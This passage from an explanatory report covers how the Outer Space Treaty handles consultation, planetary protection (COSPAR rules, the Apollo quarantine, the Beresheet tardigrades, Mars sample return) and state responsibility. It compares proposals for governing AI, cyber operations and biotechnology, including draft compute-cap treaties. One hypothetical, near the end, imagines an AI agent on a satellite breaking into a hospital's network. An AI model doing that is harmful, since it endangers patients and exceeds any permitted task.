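States do have a consultation procedure for satellite radio frequencies. Under the rules of the International Telecommunication Union, a government files the details of a planned satellite network, and the Union publishes them. Other governments normally have four months to object that the network would interfere with theirs, and the governments concerned then try to work out a solution. A state that skips these steps cannot claim international protection for its frequencies, so it has a reason to take part. Article IX has no filing system, no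 deadline, and no automatic consequence for a state that ignores it.

The Union's rules cover radio signals but not reflected sunlight. Since SpaceX began launching Starlink satellites in large numbers in 2019, astronomers have complained that the satellites leave bright streaks across telescope images. The response has mostly come through national regulators and voluntary agreements. In 2023, for example, SpaceX agreed with the US National Science Foundation to work on making its satellites dimmer. COPUOS has also taken up the subject.

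Reflect Orbital, a Californian start-up, wants to put mirrors in orbit to light places on the ground after dark. In 2025 it applied to the FCC for permission to launch a test satellite with a mirror about 18 metres across, and astronomers objected, as they had to West Ford. The FCC accepts comments from the public, including foreigners, but its procedure does not require it to consult other governments.

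Many of the world's largest telescopes are in Chile, a party to the treaty. The treaty leaves unclear whether observing the sky from the ground counts as exploring outer space. If it does, Chile could request consultation with the United States about the mirrors. The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan describe their science as work done through space as well as in it, which is a reasonable argument for counting it as exploration. On Morozov's account of the treaty, the United States would have to agree to talk but could still license the mirrors afterwards.

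## How have states managed the risk of carrying life between worlds?

Article IX tells states to avoid "harmful contamination" of other worlds and harmful changes on Earth caused by material from those worlds, but it defines neither. Governments never agreed on a procedure for the article's duty to consult, but scientists have written detailed rules on contamination, and space agencies have mostly followed them. These measures, known as planetary protection, aim to prevent forward contamination, in which a spacecraft carries Earth life to another world, and backward contamination, in which it brings alien life to Earth.

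Nobody has found life beyond the Earth, so the chance that a returned rock will harm anyone is probably very small. But a harmful organism that spread here could do more damage than any government could pay for. Forward contamination, which means carrying life from Earth to other worlds, would not hurt people. But if bacteria from Earth grew on Mars, biologists might never be able to tell whether Mars had life of its own.

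### COSPAR's categories

The rules come from the Committee on Space Research (COSPAR). In the 1960s, the Americans had wanted its consultative group to review risky experiments. COSPAR (2026) describes its planetary protection policy as voluntary and "non-legally binding", and offers it as a guide to complying with the treaty. The policy sorts missions into five categories by where they are going and what they will do there.

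| Category | Missions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| I | Any mission to a body that tells us little about the origin of life, such as Jupiter's moon Io | Basic documentation |
| II | Any mission to the Moon, Venus, Jupiter or a comet | Documentation; for Moon landers, a list of certain organic materials |
| III | Flybys and orbiters of Mars and icy worlds | Clean assembly, and a low chance of crashing or few microbes on board |
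| IV | Landers on Mars and icy worlds | Microbe counts and, for some missions, sterilization |
| V | Any mission that returns to Earth, in addition to its outbound category | Strict containment if the sample might hold life ("restricted" return) |

The policy interprets "harmful" narrowly. It protects only the Earth and research into how life begins, so a mining company that wrecked a lifeless crater would not violate it.

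Under the 2026 version, planners of missions to icy worlds such as Jupiter's moon Europa must assume the stricter category unless they can show a chance below one in 10,000 that any part of the spacecraft will reach somewhere warmer than −28°C within 1,000 years. No known Earth organism can reproduce below that temperature. For Ganymede, another of Jupiter's moons, researchers calculated that material would take at least 7,000 years to reach anywhere that warm, so Europe's JUICE orbiter qualified for Category II.

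COSPAR's policy is voluntary, but it can still have legal effects. NASA applies similar rules to its own missions, and a government can make compliance a condition of a private operator's licence. A state that ignored the policy would also find it hard to argue that it had taken the "appropriate measures" that Article IX requires. Officials from the American, European, Chinese, Russian, Indian and Japanese space agencies sit on the panel that maintains the policy, so agencies whose missions it covers help write it. Until recently, the policy contained little about companies. The 2021 version cited only Article IX, and COSPAR (2024) added Article VI to cover non-governmental entities.

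### A budget for contaminating Mars

The numerical limits date from the 1960s. In 1964 COSPAR asked for less than one chance in 10,000 that a lander carried even one living microbe. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the physicist Sidney Coleman published the reasoning behind such standards the following year. They estimated how many landings biologists would need to search Mars for life, and wanted a 99.9 per cent chance of finishing before a spacecraft contaminated the planet. By the end of the decade COSPAR had adopted the corresponding limit, a one in 1,000 chance of contamination from all missions to the planet combined. Planners divided that limit among the spacefaring countries, giving the largest shares to the United States and the Soviet Union.

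One in a thousand is still COSPAR's default limit. To see how it constrains a single lander, suppose ten missions share it equally, so that each may run a risk of one in 10,000. The risk from one lander is roughly

risk ≈ N × p

where N is the number of bacterial spores on board and p is the chance that any one of them gets loose, finds a suitable spot and grows. Spores are dormant bacteria that survive heat and dryness, and engineers count them because they are the hardest to kill.

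Each of NASA's two Viking landers, which reached Mars in 1976, could have up to 300,000 spores (N) on its surfaces before sterilization. If each spore had a one-in-a-million chance (p) of contaminating Mars, N × p would be 0.3, or about a one-in-four chance of contamination per lander. NASA therefore baked the landers at about 112°C. COSPAR credits such treatment with reducing the count at least 10,000-fold, which would leave at most 30 spores and a risk of three in 100,000, within the budget.

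Viking's findings made Mars look much less hospitable. In 1978 a committee of the US National Research Council put the chance of growth on most of the Martian surface below one in ten billion. With that value of p, an unbaked lander with 300,000 spores also has a risk of three in 100,000, so the new estimate lowered the calculated risk as much as baking had. In 1992 the council recommended that ordinary landers need only be as clean as Viking was before baking, and COSPAR later agreed.

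COSPAR's current limits for an ordinary Mars lander are 300,000 spores on its surfaces, an average of 300 per square metre, and 500,000 in total, including those sealed inside materials. The limit of 30 surface spores still applies to equipment that is used to search for living organisms or that enters a "special region", where Earth microbes might be able to grow. These figures are less exact than they look, because the standard test counts only microbes that survive 15 minutes at 80°C and then grow in a laboratory dish, and p remains an informed guess about a planet that nobody has visited. The spore limits apply to each mission separately, so the total risk rises with the number of missions.

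### The limit on releasing a particle

For a restricted return, COSPAR requires planners to "break the chain of contact" with the other world, so that anything that has touched that world is sealed or sterilized before it reaches Earth. If the container may have failed and the sample can't be sterilized, the mission must abandon the sample in space. Scientists must test a returned sample for life and biological hazards, or sterilize it, before sharing any of it.

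COSPAR sets no numerical limit on the risk of a leak, but planners of Mars missions in the United States and Europe have used a limit of one in a million for the chance of releasing a single unsterilized Martian particle into the Earth's environment. In 2012 an expert group convened by the European Science Foundation kept this probability but lowered the minimum particle size it covers from 0.2 micrometres, about the size of the smallest bacteria, to 0.01 micrometres, because viruses and other carriers of genes can be far smaller than bacteria.

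The one-in-a-million limit for sample return appears to follow a convention among American regulators, who had treated a lifetime cancer risk of that size as negligible since the 1970s. The figure does not come from any calculation about Mars.

A disaster would require a leak, a living organism in the sample, and an organism able to survive and spread on Earth. Engineers can estimate only the chance of a leak, so it is sensible to set the limit there. Nobody has data on the other two conditions, but if we assign each an invented chance of one in a thousand, a mission that met the limit would have an overall risk of one in a trillion.

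Nobody can test a one-in-a-million leak rate directly, since that would take millions of landings. Engineers instead estimate it from the failure rates of seals, parachutes and other parts. These estimates tend to leave out human mistakes and last-minute changes of plan, which caused most of the trouble when NASA tried to contain material from the Moon.

### The Apollo quarantine

According to Carter's *Moon Rocks and Moon Germs* (2001), Carl Sagan warned in 1962 that astronauts might bring back organisms that could destroy life on Earth, though he thought the possibility remote. In early July 1964, NASA still planned a sample laboratory of about 8,000 square feet with no provision for quarantine, according to a chronology by the National Academies. Later that month, public health, agriculture and army experts met and concluded that NASA should isolate the astronauts, the rocks and the spacecraft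 for at least three weeks. The Lunar Receiving Laboratory that NASA then built in Houston covered about 86,000 square feet.

Public health officials had power over NASA in the mid-1960s. In 1965 James Goddard, who ran what is now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warned that the astronauts could not come back into the country without a quarantine facility. An Interagency Committee on Back Contamination then oversaw the quarantine rules. By March 1966 NASA held nine of the committee's 17 seats, which gave it a majority on the body that supervised it. The other members came from Goddard's agency, the departments of Agriculture and the Interior, and the National Academy of Sciences.

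Staff at the laboratory handled rocks in sealed cabinets through built-in gloves, and exposed plants and animals to Moon dust to see whether they fell ill. The laboratory kept the air pressure inside the cabinets low, as biologists wanted, so that nothing could drift out. Geologists had wanted it high, to keep outside air from reaching the rocks.

In December 1968 an inspection team found 140 deficiencies in NASA's Lunar Receiving Laboratory, which was built to quarantine astronauts and samples returning from the Moon. In a simulation the following March, every laboratory in the building failed to contain its material. John Hodge, who led the inspection team, proposed testing the building with the live bacterium that causes Q fever, which spreads easily through the air. NASA managers refused, and the interagency committee that advised them on quarantine agreed, because a leak could have made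 many people ill just before the first landing. The managers were probably right about the danger, but that danger is hard to reconcile with NASA's public assurances that the building would contain an unknown organism.

NASA also changed its plan for splashdown. It had intended to lift the sealed capsule onto an aircraft carrier with the crew inside, but months before launch, managers decided that this might suffocate or drown the astronauts. Instead, the capsule would draw in outside air on the way down, and the crew would climb out at sea. Committee members complained to the press, and NASA added isolation suits for the astronauts to put on before leaving the capsule.

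Apollo 11's capsule vented into the atmosphere as it came down on 24 July 1969, and was then opened in the Pacific. The astronauts found seawater in their suits, which suggests that the suits leaked. IFLScience reports that John Rummel, a former NASA planetary protection officer, said "we would have been toast" if lunar organisms able to breed in the ocean had been present. The countries around the Pacific had no seat on the committee.

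The astronauts moved into a sealed trailer on the ship and then went to Houston. NASA counted their 21 days of quarantine from when they left the Moon. In the laboratory, a technician picked up a film magazine and found his hand covered in Moon dust, so he and five others were isolated as well. Over the next two weeks, gloves tore, a sample bag leaked, drains overflowed, and a sterilizing machine sprayed four people with contaminated liquid. By 6 August, 19 people were in quarantine, and NASA did not tell the public about most of them. Under NASA's rules, an astronaut who became seriously ill could have gone to an ordinary hospital, which would have broken the quarantine when it mattered most.

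*One Small Step for Man, One Giant Leap for Moon Microbes* (Degroot, 2023) reconstructs the breaches of the lunar quarantine from historical records. It concludes that they would probably have exposed the Earth to lunar microbes if any had existed, and that the quarantine "looked like a success only because it was not needed". The record of breaches supports this conclusion, but it can't be made more certain than "probably", because whether a particular leak would have started an outbreak depends on a hypothetical organism.

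NASA's choice at splashdown is easier to defend than its public claim that the precautions were thorough. Managers weighed a clear danger to three men against a remote danger to everyone else, and many people would have done the same. By then the committee could not stop the launch schedule, whereas Goddard's threat had worked in 1965 because NASA still needed something from him.

The Apollo 12 crew brought back a camera from Surveyor 3, a robot lander that had been on the Moon for more than two years, and in 1970 scientists found a common human mouth bacterium inside it. They concluded that the bacterium had travelled to the Moon with the lander and survived, but later researchers have suspected that laboratory staff contaminated the camera after its return. COSPAR worries about such errors because a false positive could keep a harmless sample locked away and lead to stricter rules for every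 later mission. NASA dropped the quarantine after Apollo 14, by which time the lunar samples had shown no sign of life.

### Tardigrades on the Moon

The Apollo rules depended on one government agency controlling everything that flew. On 11 April 2019 Beresheet, a lander built for the Israeli non-profit SpaceIL, crashed in the Moon's Sea of Serenity. It carried a disc-sized "lunar library" from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit that wants to store a backup of human knowledge off Earth. The package also held human hair and blood samples and thousands of dehydrated tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive for years without water, according to Scientific American's *Tardigrades Were Already on the Moon*.

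The foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack, said in an interview quoted in TechSpot's *Failed Israeli lunar lander Beresheet had a secret biological payload*, "We didn't tell them we were putting life in this thing." He said that space agencies dislike last-minute changes, so "we just decided to take the risk". SpaceIL didn't know about the animals, according to The Space Review's *The curious case of the transgressing tardigrades (part 2)*.

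Beresheet launched from Florida, so the FAA had reviewed its payload. SpaceIL had told the agency about its hazardous materials and its plans to take pictures and measure magnetism. According to Ground Based Space Matters' *No Tardigrades Here*, the foundation does not appear to have told the agency about the tardigrades. The review covers planetary protection, but officials could assess only what the applicant knew.

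The animals probably did no harm in COSPAR's sense. They cannot grow or breed without water, and the Moon was in Category II, which only required a mission to document what it did and list the main organic materials it carried. The legal problem is authorization. If sending living things to the Moon counts as a private activity in space, Article VI required a government to approve it, and no government knew it was happening. On Capurso's view that a state must ensure authorization happens, a state could be in breach even though its officials did nothing wrong. That state could be the United States, where the foundation is based, or Israel, where the operator is based.

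In 2021 COSPAR relaxed its lunar rules for most missions. Until then it had asked every lunar mission to list organic materials above one kilogram. It now asks for that full list, including materials in subsidiary payloads, only from missions that land at the lunar poles or in permanently shadowed craters. Other landers need list only propellant residues, combustion products and other volatile organic material, and orbiters need not provide a list. A lander carrying tardigrades to the Sea of Serenity today would apparently not have to list them, because the site is far from the poles. COSPAR based the polar boundaries on a 2020 National Academies study of lunar ice and other volatiles, which suggests that Beresheet was not the main reason for the change. NASA's new requirements for robotic missions took effect in September 2021 (NASA, 2022), but they do not cover private landers that fly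 without the agency.

None of these changes would catch a supplier who hides something from the operator. A regulator could require everyone who contributes cargo to sign a declaration, with penalties for a false one.

### Rocks from Mars

Mars may be the first place from which a mission brings back material under COSPAR's restricted rules. NASA's Perseverance rover has been collecting samples there since 2021, and one of them contains what the agency called the clearest sign of life yet found on the planet. NASA and the European Space Agency planned to bring the samples to Earth, but an independent review estimated that this would cost up to $11 billion and take until 2040. Live Science's *NASA's Mars Sample Return is dead* reports that in January 2026 Congress declined to support the existing programme and set aside $110 million for related technology.

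NASA is still looking for a way to bring the Perseverance samples back from Mars. A new team will start work in January 2027 and should recommend an approach by the end of that year, according to *NASA Looking for New Ways to Return Perseverance Samples From Mars* (Smith, 2026). The team will also consider whether NASA can remove certain constraints on the mission. Smith does not say which, but containment would be an obvious candidate because it adds equipment and cost. The old plan was to land a capsule in the Utah desert and take its contents to a high-security laboratory, for which NASA had not chosen a site.

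China is likely to be the first to return samples from Mars. Its Tianwen-3 mission is due to launch around 2028, drill about two metres into Mars, and return some 500 grams of material around 2031. A planetary protection laboratory in the eastern city of Hefei will sterilize, open and process the samples and assess their biological risk. Xinhua's *China to build planetary protection lab for Mars sample-return mission* (2026) reports that an official of the Deep Space Exploration Laboratory, which will help run the facility, said China would follow COSPAR's policy.

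The announcement in August 2026 left China about five years to build, equip and test the Hefei laboratory. NASA had about three years between getting the money for its Houston building and the first Moon landing, and it ran out of time. China can draw on half a century's experience with laboratories for dangerous diseases. But it will also have to keep the samples clean enough to search for life, so it will face the old disagreement between geologists and biologists over air pressure.

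Other governments will have to rely on China's assurances that the material it brings back is safe. COSPAR reviews a mission only if the state asks, and it cannot inspect laboratories. Article IX requires China to avoid harming the Earth's environment with that material. But the article's duty to consult concerns interference with other states' space activities, so a neighbour worried about an outbreak would have a weak basis for demanding talks. NASA has the most experience of lunar quarantine, but American law restricts its cooperation with China, so it is poorly placed to help.

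### Are the rules too strict or too weak?

The invasive-species biologist Anthony Ricciardi and Frederick Moxley, a former Pentagon adviser, argued in *Ambio* in May 2026 that precautions have not kept up with the risk. They call the chance of a disaster "largely unknowable" and want robots to examine samples in a sealed laboratory on the Moon, according to Gizmodo's *Biologists Want NASA to Build a Quarantine Lab for Alien Germs*. They note that bacteria on the International Space Station have developed resistance to several drugs, so returning astronauts might also bring back altered Earth germs.

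Ricciardi's comparison with invasive species has some merit, since people have often moved an organism and discovered the damage too late. But those organisms came from the same planet and shared its chemistry. A lunar laboratory would also clash with COSPAR's policy, which treats the Earth and the Moon as one environment so that people can travel freely between them. A leak on the Moon could end that free travel. J. Andy Spry, a planetary protection specialist, told Scientific American that an isolation facility on Earth is a reasonable approach, and envisions one with the highest level of biological security.

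Critics on the other side think the rules guard against something that happens naturally, since impacts on Mars throw rocks into space and some fall to Earth as meteorites. COSPAR exempts asteroid and small-moon samples from containment if similar material already reaches Earth naturally, but it doesn't apply that test to Mars. The distinction is defensible because most Martian meteorites were exposed to radiation in space for hundreds of thousands of years or more, whereas Tianwen-3 would bring back sealed material from underground in less than a year.

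The critics have a better case on forward contamination. In 2021 a National Academies committee found that NASA could relax the spore limits for landers that stay near the surface and away from places where microbes might grow. COSPAR cited that study in its 2026 policy but kept the limits.

Crewed missions will make contamination limits much harder to meet. A person carries tens of trillions of bacteria, and no spacesuit or habitat is perfectly sealed. COSPAR insists that planetary protection goals should not be relaxed for astronauts, but it accepts that a crew cannot do all its work inside closed systems, and it has set no spore limit for crewed missions. If a company asks to land people on Mars before COSPAR sets one, the government that licenses the company will have to decide how much contamination is harmful.

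## Who has proposed the same structure for AI, cyber operations and biotechnology?

Writers on other technologies cite the Outer Space Treaty for different reasons. Verity Harding, then at the AI company DeepMind, presented it in 2020 as proof that rival powers can agree on a new technology. Samuel White, a researcher at the National University of Singapore's Centre for International Law, wants to copy its rule that states answer for private conduct. Several draft treaties on AI would also require governments to police private developers, but these drafts are based mainly on arms control.

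### Proof that rivals can agree

In *Lessons from history* (2020), Harding responded to people in AI who thought global tensions had made any worldwide agreement unattainable. She pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union concluded the treaty "at a time at least as unsafe and complicated as today's world". She also called the treaty's limited scope "a feature and not a flaw". She discussed the space race again in her book *AI Needs You* (2024).

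Harding's post leaves out Article VI, the part of the treaty that bears most directly on AI companies. She wrote that the treaty's drafters did not expect private actors ever to afford space exploration, and that the abilities of companies such as SpaceX "are not accounted for". But Article VI came out of an argument about whether companies should be allowed in space at all. Her claim that the treaty does not deal with buying and selling assets is better supported, as the disputes over satellites sold in orbit show.

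The treaty is also a weaker precedent for agreement between rivals than she suggests, because its rule on private companies required little change from either superpower.

Quartz, a business news site, put Harding's argument to Zia Khan, who leads the Rockefeller Foundation's work on technology and innovation. Khan thought any rules written now would be wrong or soon out of date, so governments should also create a body that can revise them. Space law supports his view. COSPAR has revised its contamination policy repeatedly, most recently in 2026, while Article IX has not changed since 1967.

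### Hackers and satellites

White made his proposal in *Time to Treat Hackers Like Satellites* (2025), on the Lieber Institute's law-of-war blog at the US Military Academy. He is concerned with ransomware gangs and "patriotic" hackers who work from countries whose governments tolerate or quietly encourage them. When such a group cripples another country's infrastructure, the hackers' home government can say they were private citizens.

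Under White's proposal, states "would be internationally responsible for harmful cyber operations launched from within their borders", whoever carried them out. General international law already forbids states from knowingly letting their territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights, as the International Court of Justice held in *Corfu Channel*. White's main change would be to remove the need to prove that the state knew.

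It is less clear how far White's rule would go. He writes that it would make it unnecessary to rely on due diligence, but also that the focus would be on where an operation came from and whether the state had "authorised, supervised, or made real efforts to prevent" it. A government that made real efforts and failed would presumably have a defence, as it would under due diligence. If territory alone decided the matter, a government would answer even for a gang that its police had been hunting for years. Space lawyers disagree about Article VI along similar lines, and White acknowledges that the Woomera Manual, a guide to the law of military space operations, is more cautious than he is.

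Authorization would also do little against hackers. No government licenses ransomware, which would leave only supervision. A space regulator can supervise the few companies that can buy a launch, but supervising everyone who might write malicious software would mean watching a large part of the population.

White's reliance on territory causes a further difficulty. If a gang in one country rents servers in a second and sends its attack through hijacked home routers in a third, the attack could be said to come from any of the three. The victim may find it easy to trace the attack to the routers, but the third country's government probably had the least to do with it.

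### Article VI for AI developers

Few people, if any, have proposed Article VI itself for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The closest attempt is a grant application on Manifund, a website where researchers look for funding. The applicant, a lawyer who advises companies on the EU's AI Act, asked for $28,000 to begin studying how commercial space law could be adapted to AI. The applicant argues that aviation and nuclear power are poorer models because their operators work under clear national jurisdiction, while space companies and AI developers can both harm people around the world who had no say in the companies' activities.

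The project would study liability, compulsory insurance, the legal duties of company boards and contractual rights to audit. Insurers, customers and courts would use these private-law tools against the company, but its government would not have to answer to other governments. The project therefore borrows from the rules on paying for damage but leaves out Article VI's main idea. It is a research plan and has not yet made recommendations. Its premise that AI developers lack a clear home jurisdiction is doubtful, since their offices and data centres stand on some state's territory.

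Other writers apply Article VI as it stands to AI used in space. McGill University's *Artificial Intelligence in Outer Space* concerns the responsibility of the software developer's state. If a company in one country writes the program that steers another country's satellite, the developer's government might have to answer for what the satellite does. That would extend the "national activities" a state answers for to include supplying software, but it would not affect AI used on Earth.

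Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* takes Intelsat, rather than the Outer Space Treaty, as its model. Intelsat was the international organization that ran the first worldwide satellite network, and Comsat represented the United States in it. Forethought, a research organization, proposes an international project with a monopoly, in law or in practice, on developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. A legal monopoly would go well beyond Article VI, because no company could develop AGI independently even if its government was willing to supervise it. In that respect it resembles the Soviet proposal of 1962 to reserve space for states, but the motive is different, since one of Forethought's aims is to stop the leading country from sliding into dictatorship.

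### Draft treaties that limit training

Other authors have drafted treaties that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model. The limits are set in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that computer chips perform.

Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence*, would ban civilian and military systems that took more than 10²⁴ operations to develop. Developers of systems that took between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ would have to show that they were following safeguards such as risk assessments and outside audits. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (September 2026), Miotti was still urging governments to act before "another warning shot".

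The draft puts nearly all its duties on states. Each party "undertakes to prohibit" the largest systems, "undertakes to regulate" the smaller ones and must take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty. Article XI uses the word "responsibility", as Article VI of the space treaty does, but the responsibility is "to impose its own regulations" on dangerous developers under the state's jurisdiction. A government would be in breach if its own army trained a forbidden system, but probably not if a company deceived it despite a sound law and competent inspectors.

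*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a low ceiling given that Scher and colleagues estimate the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

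Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval, much as a satellite needs a licence under Article VI. A company's government would report the planned run to an international technical body and provide the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing at the site. An American company would therefore need a Chinese inspector's signature, and a Chinese company an American inspector's, whereas under Article VI a government decides alone whether to license its companies.

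The agreement is much closer to ordinary law in how it deals with a company that breaks the limit. Each party agrees "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed it. Those words could guarantee that no company will ever exceed the limit, or they could only forbid a government to allow a company to exceed it or to continue doing so. The same article requires a party that discovers a forbidden run to report and halt it, and the run can resume only with the technical body's approval. This favours the narrower meaning, because it makes discovery the point at which the government must act. It doesn't settle the question, because a state that had guaranteed compliance would also have to end the breach.

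A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares. The draft uses stronger language, requiring each state to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence within its borders and jurisdiction. Each state would also need an agency with power to penalize forbidden research.

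In Bosnia's case against Serbia, the International Court of Justice held that the duty to prevent genocide requires a state to use all the means reasonably available to it, but does not require it to succeed. The Court said it was not ruling on duties of prevention in other treaties, so the drafters would need to state their intention if they wanted a guarantee of success.

The table compares how each text would treat a government that regulates carefully but is deceived by a company.

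| Text | The state's duty | Does the deceived government break the treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Article VI, on Cheng's reading | Answer for private activities and assure that they comply | Yes, if the company does what the treaty forbids |
| Miotti | Prohibit, regulate and enforce | Probably not |
| Scher and colleagues | Not permit forbidden runs, and halt any it discovers | Probably not, if it reports and halts the run |
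| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Prohibit and prevent | Probably not, but other states may still act against the project |

The last row refers to what the draft calls "Protective Actions". If there were credible evidence that a state "or other actor" was trying to build superintelligence in violation of the treaty, other parties could sabotage the project, seize its chips or attack its hardware. They would have to treat this as a last resort and, except in an emergency, try measures such as sanctions first. They would not have to show that the government was at fault, so a government that had kept all its own commitments could still have a data centre on its territory destroyed.

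Arms control is a reasonable model for these proposals because they aim to stop an activity, whereas Article VI permits one under supervision. But a treaty could do both by forbidding large training runs and adding one sentence providing that a private run counts as the act of the state with jurisdiction over it. On Cheng's reading, the Outer Space Treaty already combines the two for nuclear weapons in orbit.

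The duration of such duties is also unsettled. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers when governments should relax the kind of limit that Scher and colleagues propose. Finke recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for safe development. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, because builders have completed a frontier data centre in about that time and a longer notice period might let a country outside the agreement catch up. The Outer Space Treaty requires a year's notice.

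### Certifying whole jurisdictions

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed an international organization that would inspect and certify states but leave them to regulate companies. Certified states would refuse imports whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states, and could also refuse to sell those states specialized chips.

Civil aviation already works somewhat like this. If the US Federal Aviation Administration finds that another country's aviation authority falls below international standards, that country's airlines cannot open new routes to the United States. The government loses its standing for poor supervision, even if none of its airlines has crashed.

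Under Trager and colleagues' plan, a state would similarly answer for the quality of its oversight and not for each developer's conduct. The penalty could still be severe, because every AI company in the country would lose its foreign customers, including those that had followed the rules. Companies would therefore have a reason to want a competent regulator at home. Governments would also have a way to check each other's licensing before an accident, which Article VI does not provide. A state with a large domestic market and its own chip industry would have less to fear from losing its certificate.

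### A duty that may already exist

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that governments already have a duty to regulate AI. They start from the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone measures against serious or irreversible harm. They consider this a general principle of international law that covers the risk of human extinction from AI. They combine it with the right to life in human rights law, which obliges governments to protect people as well as to refrain from killing them. They conclude that a state must act to reduce the risk even though experts disagree about how large it is.

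The first step is the most open to challenge. Druzin and colleagues accept that lawyers still debate the exact content of the precautionary principle. In its 2011 opinion on seabed mining, the Seabed Disputes Chamber saw only a trend towards making the precautionary approach part of customary law. In *Pulp Mills*, the International Court of Justice said only that the approach might help to interpret the river treaty between Argentina and Uruguay.

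The right to life gives firmer support for a duty to regulate private companies. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that states must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from private people. But human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own territory or jurisdiction. This limit matters little for extinction, which would kill the state's own people too, but it would matter more if an American system caused a disaster confined to Kenya.

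Even if Druzin and colleagues are right, a state would be responsible only for failing to regulate. The duty to regulate would apply without a new treaty, so it could bind governments that would never sign one. But it would not specify what a licence must contain or how much risk is acceptable.

### Rules already in force for biotechnology

In biotechnology, two existing treaties come closest to Article VI. Neither makes a private laboratory's conduct the state's own.

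Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires each party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the development, production and possession of biological weapons. The duty covers its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction or control, so it applies to what private people do there. In 1993 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo. When this became known later in the 1990s, other governments treated it as terrorism and not as a Japanese weapons programme, although Japan was a party to the convention.

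The convention has no international inspectors and does not require governments to license laboratories. It also covers weapons but not accidents. If a dangerous virus escaped from a company that was studying it to make a vaccine, the company would not have done anything that Article IV obliges its government to prevent.

The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, adopted in 2010 and in force since 2018, covers accidents, but only those involving genetically modified organisms that have crossed a border. It applies to significant damage to biological diversity, taking risks to human health into account. Suppose modified fish imported by a farm escape and displace a native species. The government of the country where this happens must require the responsible operator to assess the damage and take measures against it. The operator might be the farm, the exporter or the company that developed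 the fish. If the operator does nothing, officials can do the work themselves and charge the operator for it.

This is the opposite of the Liability Convention, which puts the cost on the state. The Supplementary Protocol does not change the general law of state responsibility, so the exporting country's government would be responsible only if it had broken some other obligation. The United States, which has one of the world's largest biotechnology industries, is not a party.

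### Telling other governments

The Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, which the Supplementary Protocol adds to, is stricter than Article IX about warning others. A country must normally consent before anyone first ships it a modified organism meant for release into the environment, which is the kind of veto that Western governments rejected for space experiments. Only the importing country has this veto, even if the organism could easily spread to its neighbours. If an accidental release is likely to do significant harm across a border, the government where it happened must notify the states that may be affected and consult them immediately.

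The draft AI treaties would set up similar arrangements. Miotti's would create a hotline between national leaders for AI emergencies and require private developers to share evidence of dangerous capabilities. Scher and colleagues would have governments report large training runs before they begin, which is closer to what Article IX requires.

The United States and China have since taken a smaller step. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported that month in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026). The two governments planned a further exchange by November.

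The channel gives each government someone to contact, which might have helped in 2021, when China said its emails about Starlink had gone unanswered. But an incident channel is mainly useful once something has gone wrong, whereas Article IX applies while a state is still planning a risky activity. The channel also connects only two governments, so a third country that an AI system might harm would have to hear about the danger from one of them. Each government can pass on only what it knows, and in September 2026 the United States had no federal licence that required AI developers to report their plans.

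## What would the rule change if it applied to a frontier AI developer?

Article VI already applies to some AI. A company that runs AI models on a satellite is operating a space object, so a state has to authorize and supervise it, whatever the satellite's computers are used for.

### AI in orbit

Several companies want to build data centres in space, where satellites in suitable orbits get almost constant sunlight for power. In November 2025 Starcloud, now one of the four firms in the American certification pilot, launched a satellite carrying an Nvidia H100 chip. Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the FCC for permission to launch up to a million satellites as an orbital data centre. An FCC licence would not cover the AI models running on the satellites.

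Suppose an AI agent on such a satellite broke into a hospital's network on the ground. The supervising state would have to answer for the satellite's orbit, but for the break-in only if computing for customers on Earth counts as an activity "in outer space". The closest precedent is satellite television. In 1982 the General Assembly declared that states should bear international responsibility for direct television broadcasts by satellite under their jurisdiction, even though any harm would occur on the ground. The resolution is not binding, and the United States voted against it.

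AI also steers satellites such as Starlink's, which change course automatically to avoid collisions. In a McGill University commentary, Stefan-Michael Wedenig argues that the state where a developer writes software for use in space should answer for it under Article VI. Space lawyers seem to agree that work on Earth counts as a space activity if it is mainly directed towards space, and he thinks writing such software qualifies. He considers the activity "national" because the developer works on that state's territory, where no other government could effectively license or inspect it. He accepts that several states could be responsible if a team is spread across several countries.

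But this argument would also cover a factory that makes solar panels for satellites, whereas licensing laws like Britain's regulate whoever launches or operates the satellite. The operator decides whether to install the software, so the operator's government can require tests first. Wedenig's test would also exclude most frontier AI developers. If an operator adapted a general-purpose model to steer its satellites, the model's developer would not have written it primarily for space.

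*Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024), a study of AI in space by a working group of the International Institute of Space Law, discusses a possible UN resolution on the subject. The institute says the study is not its formal position.

### The Medicare portal

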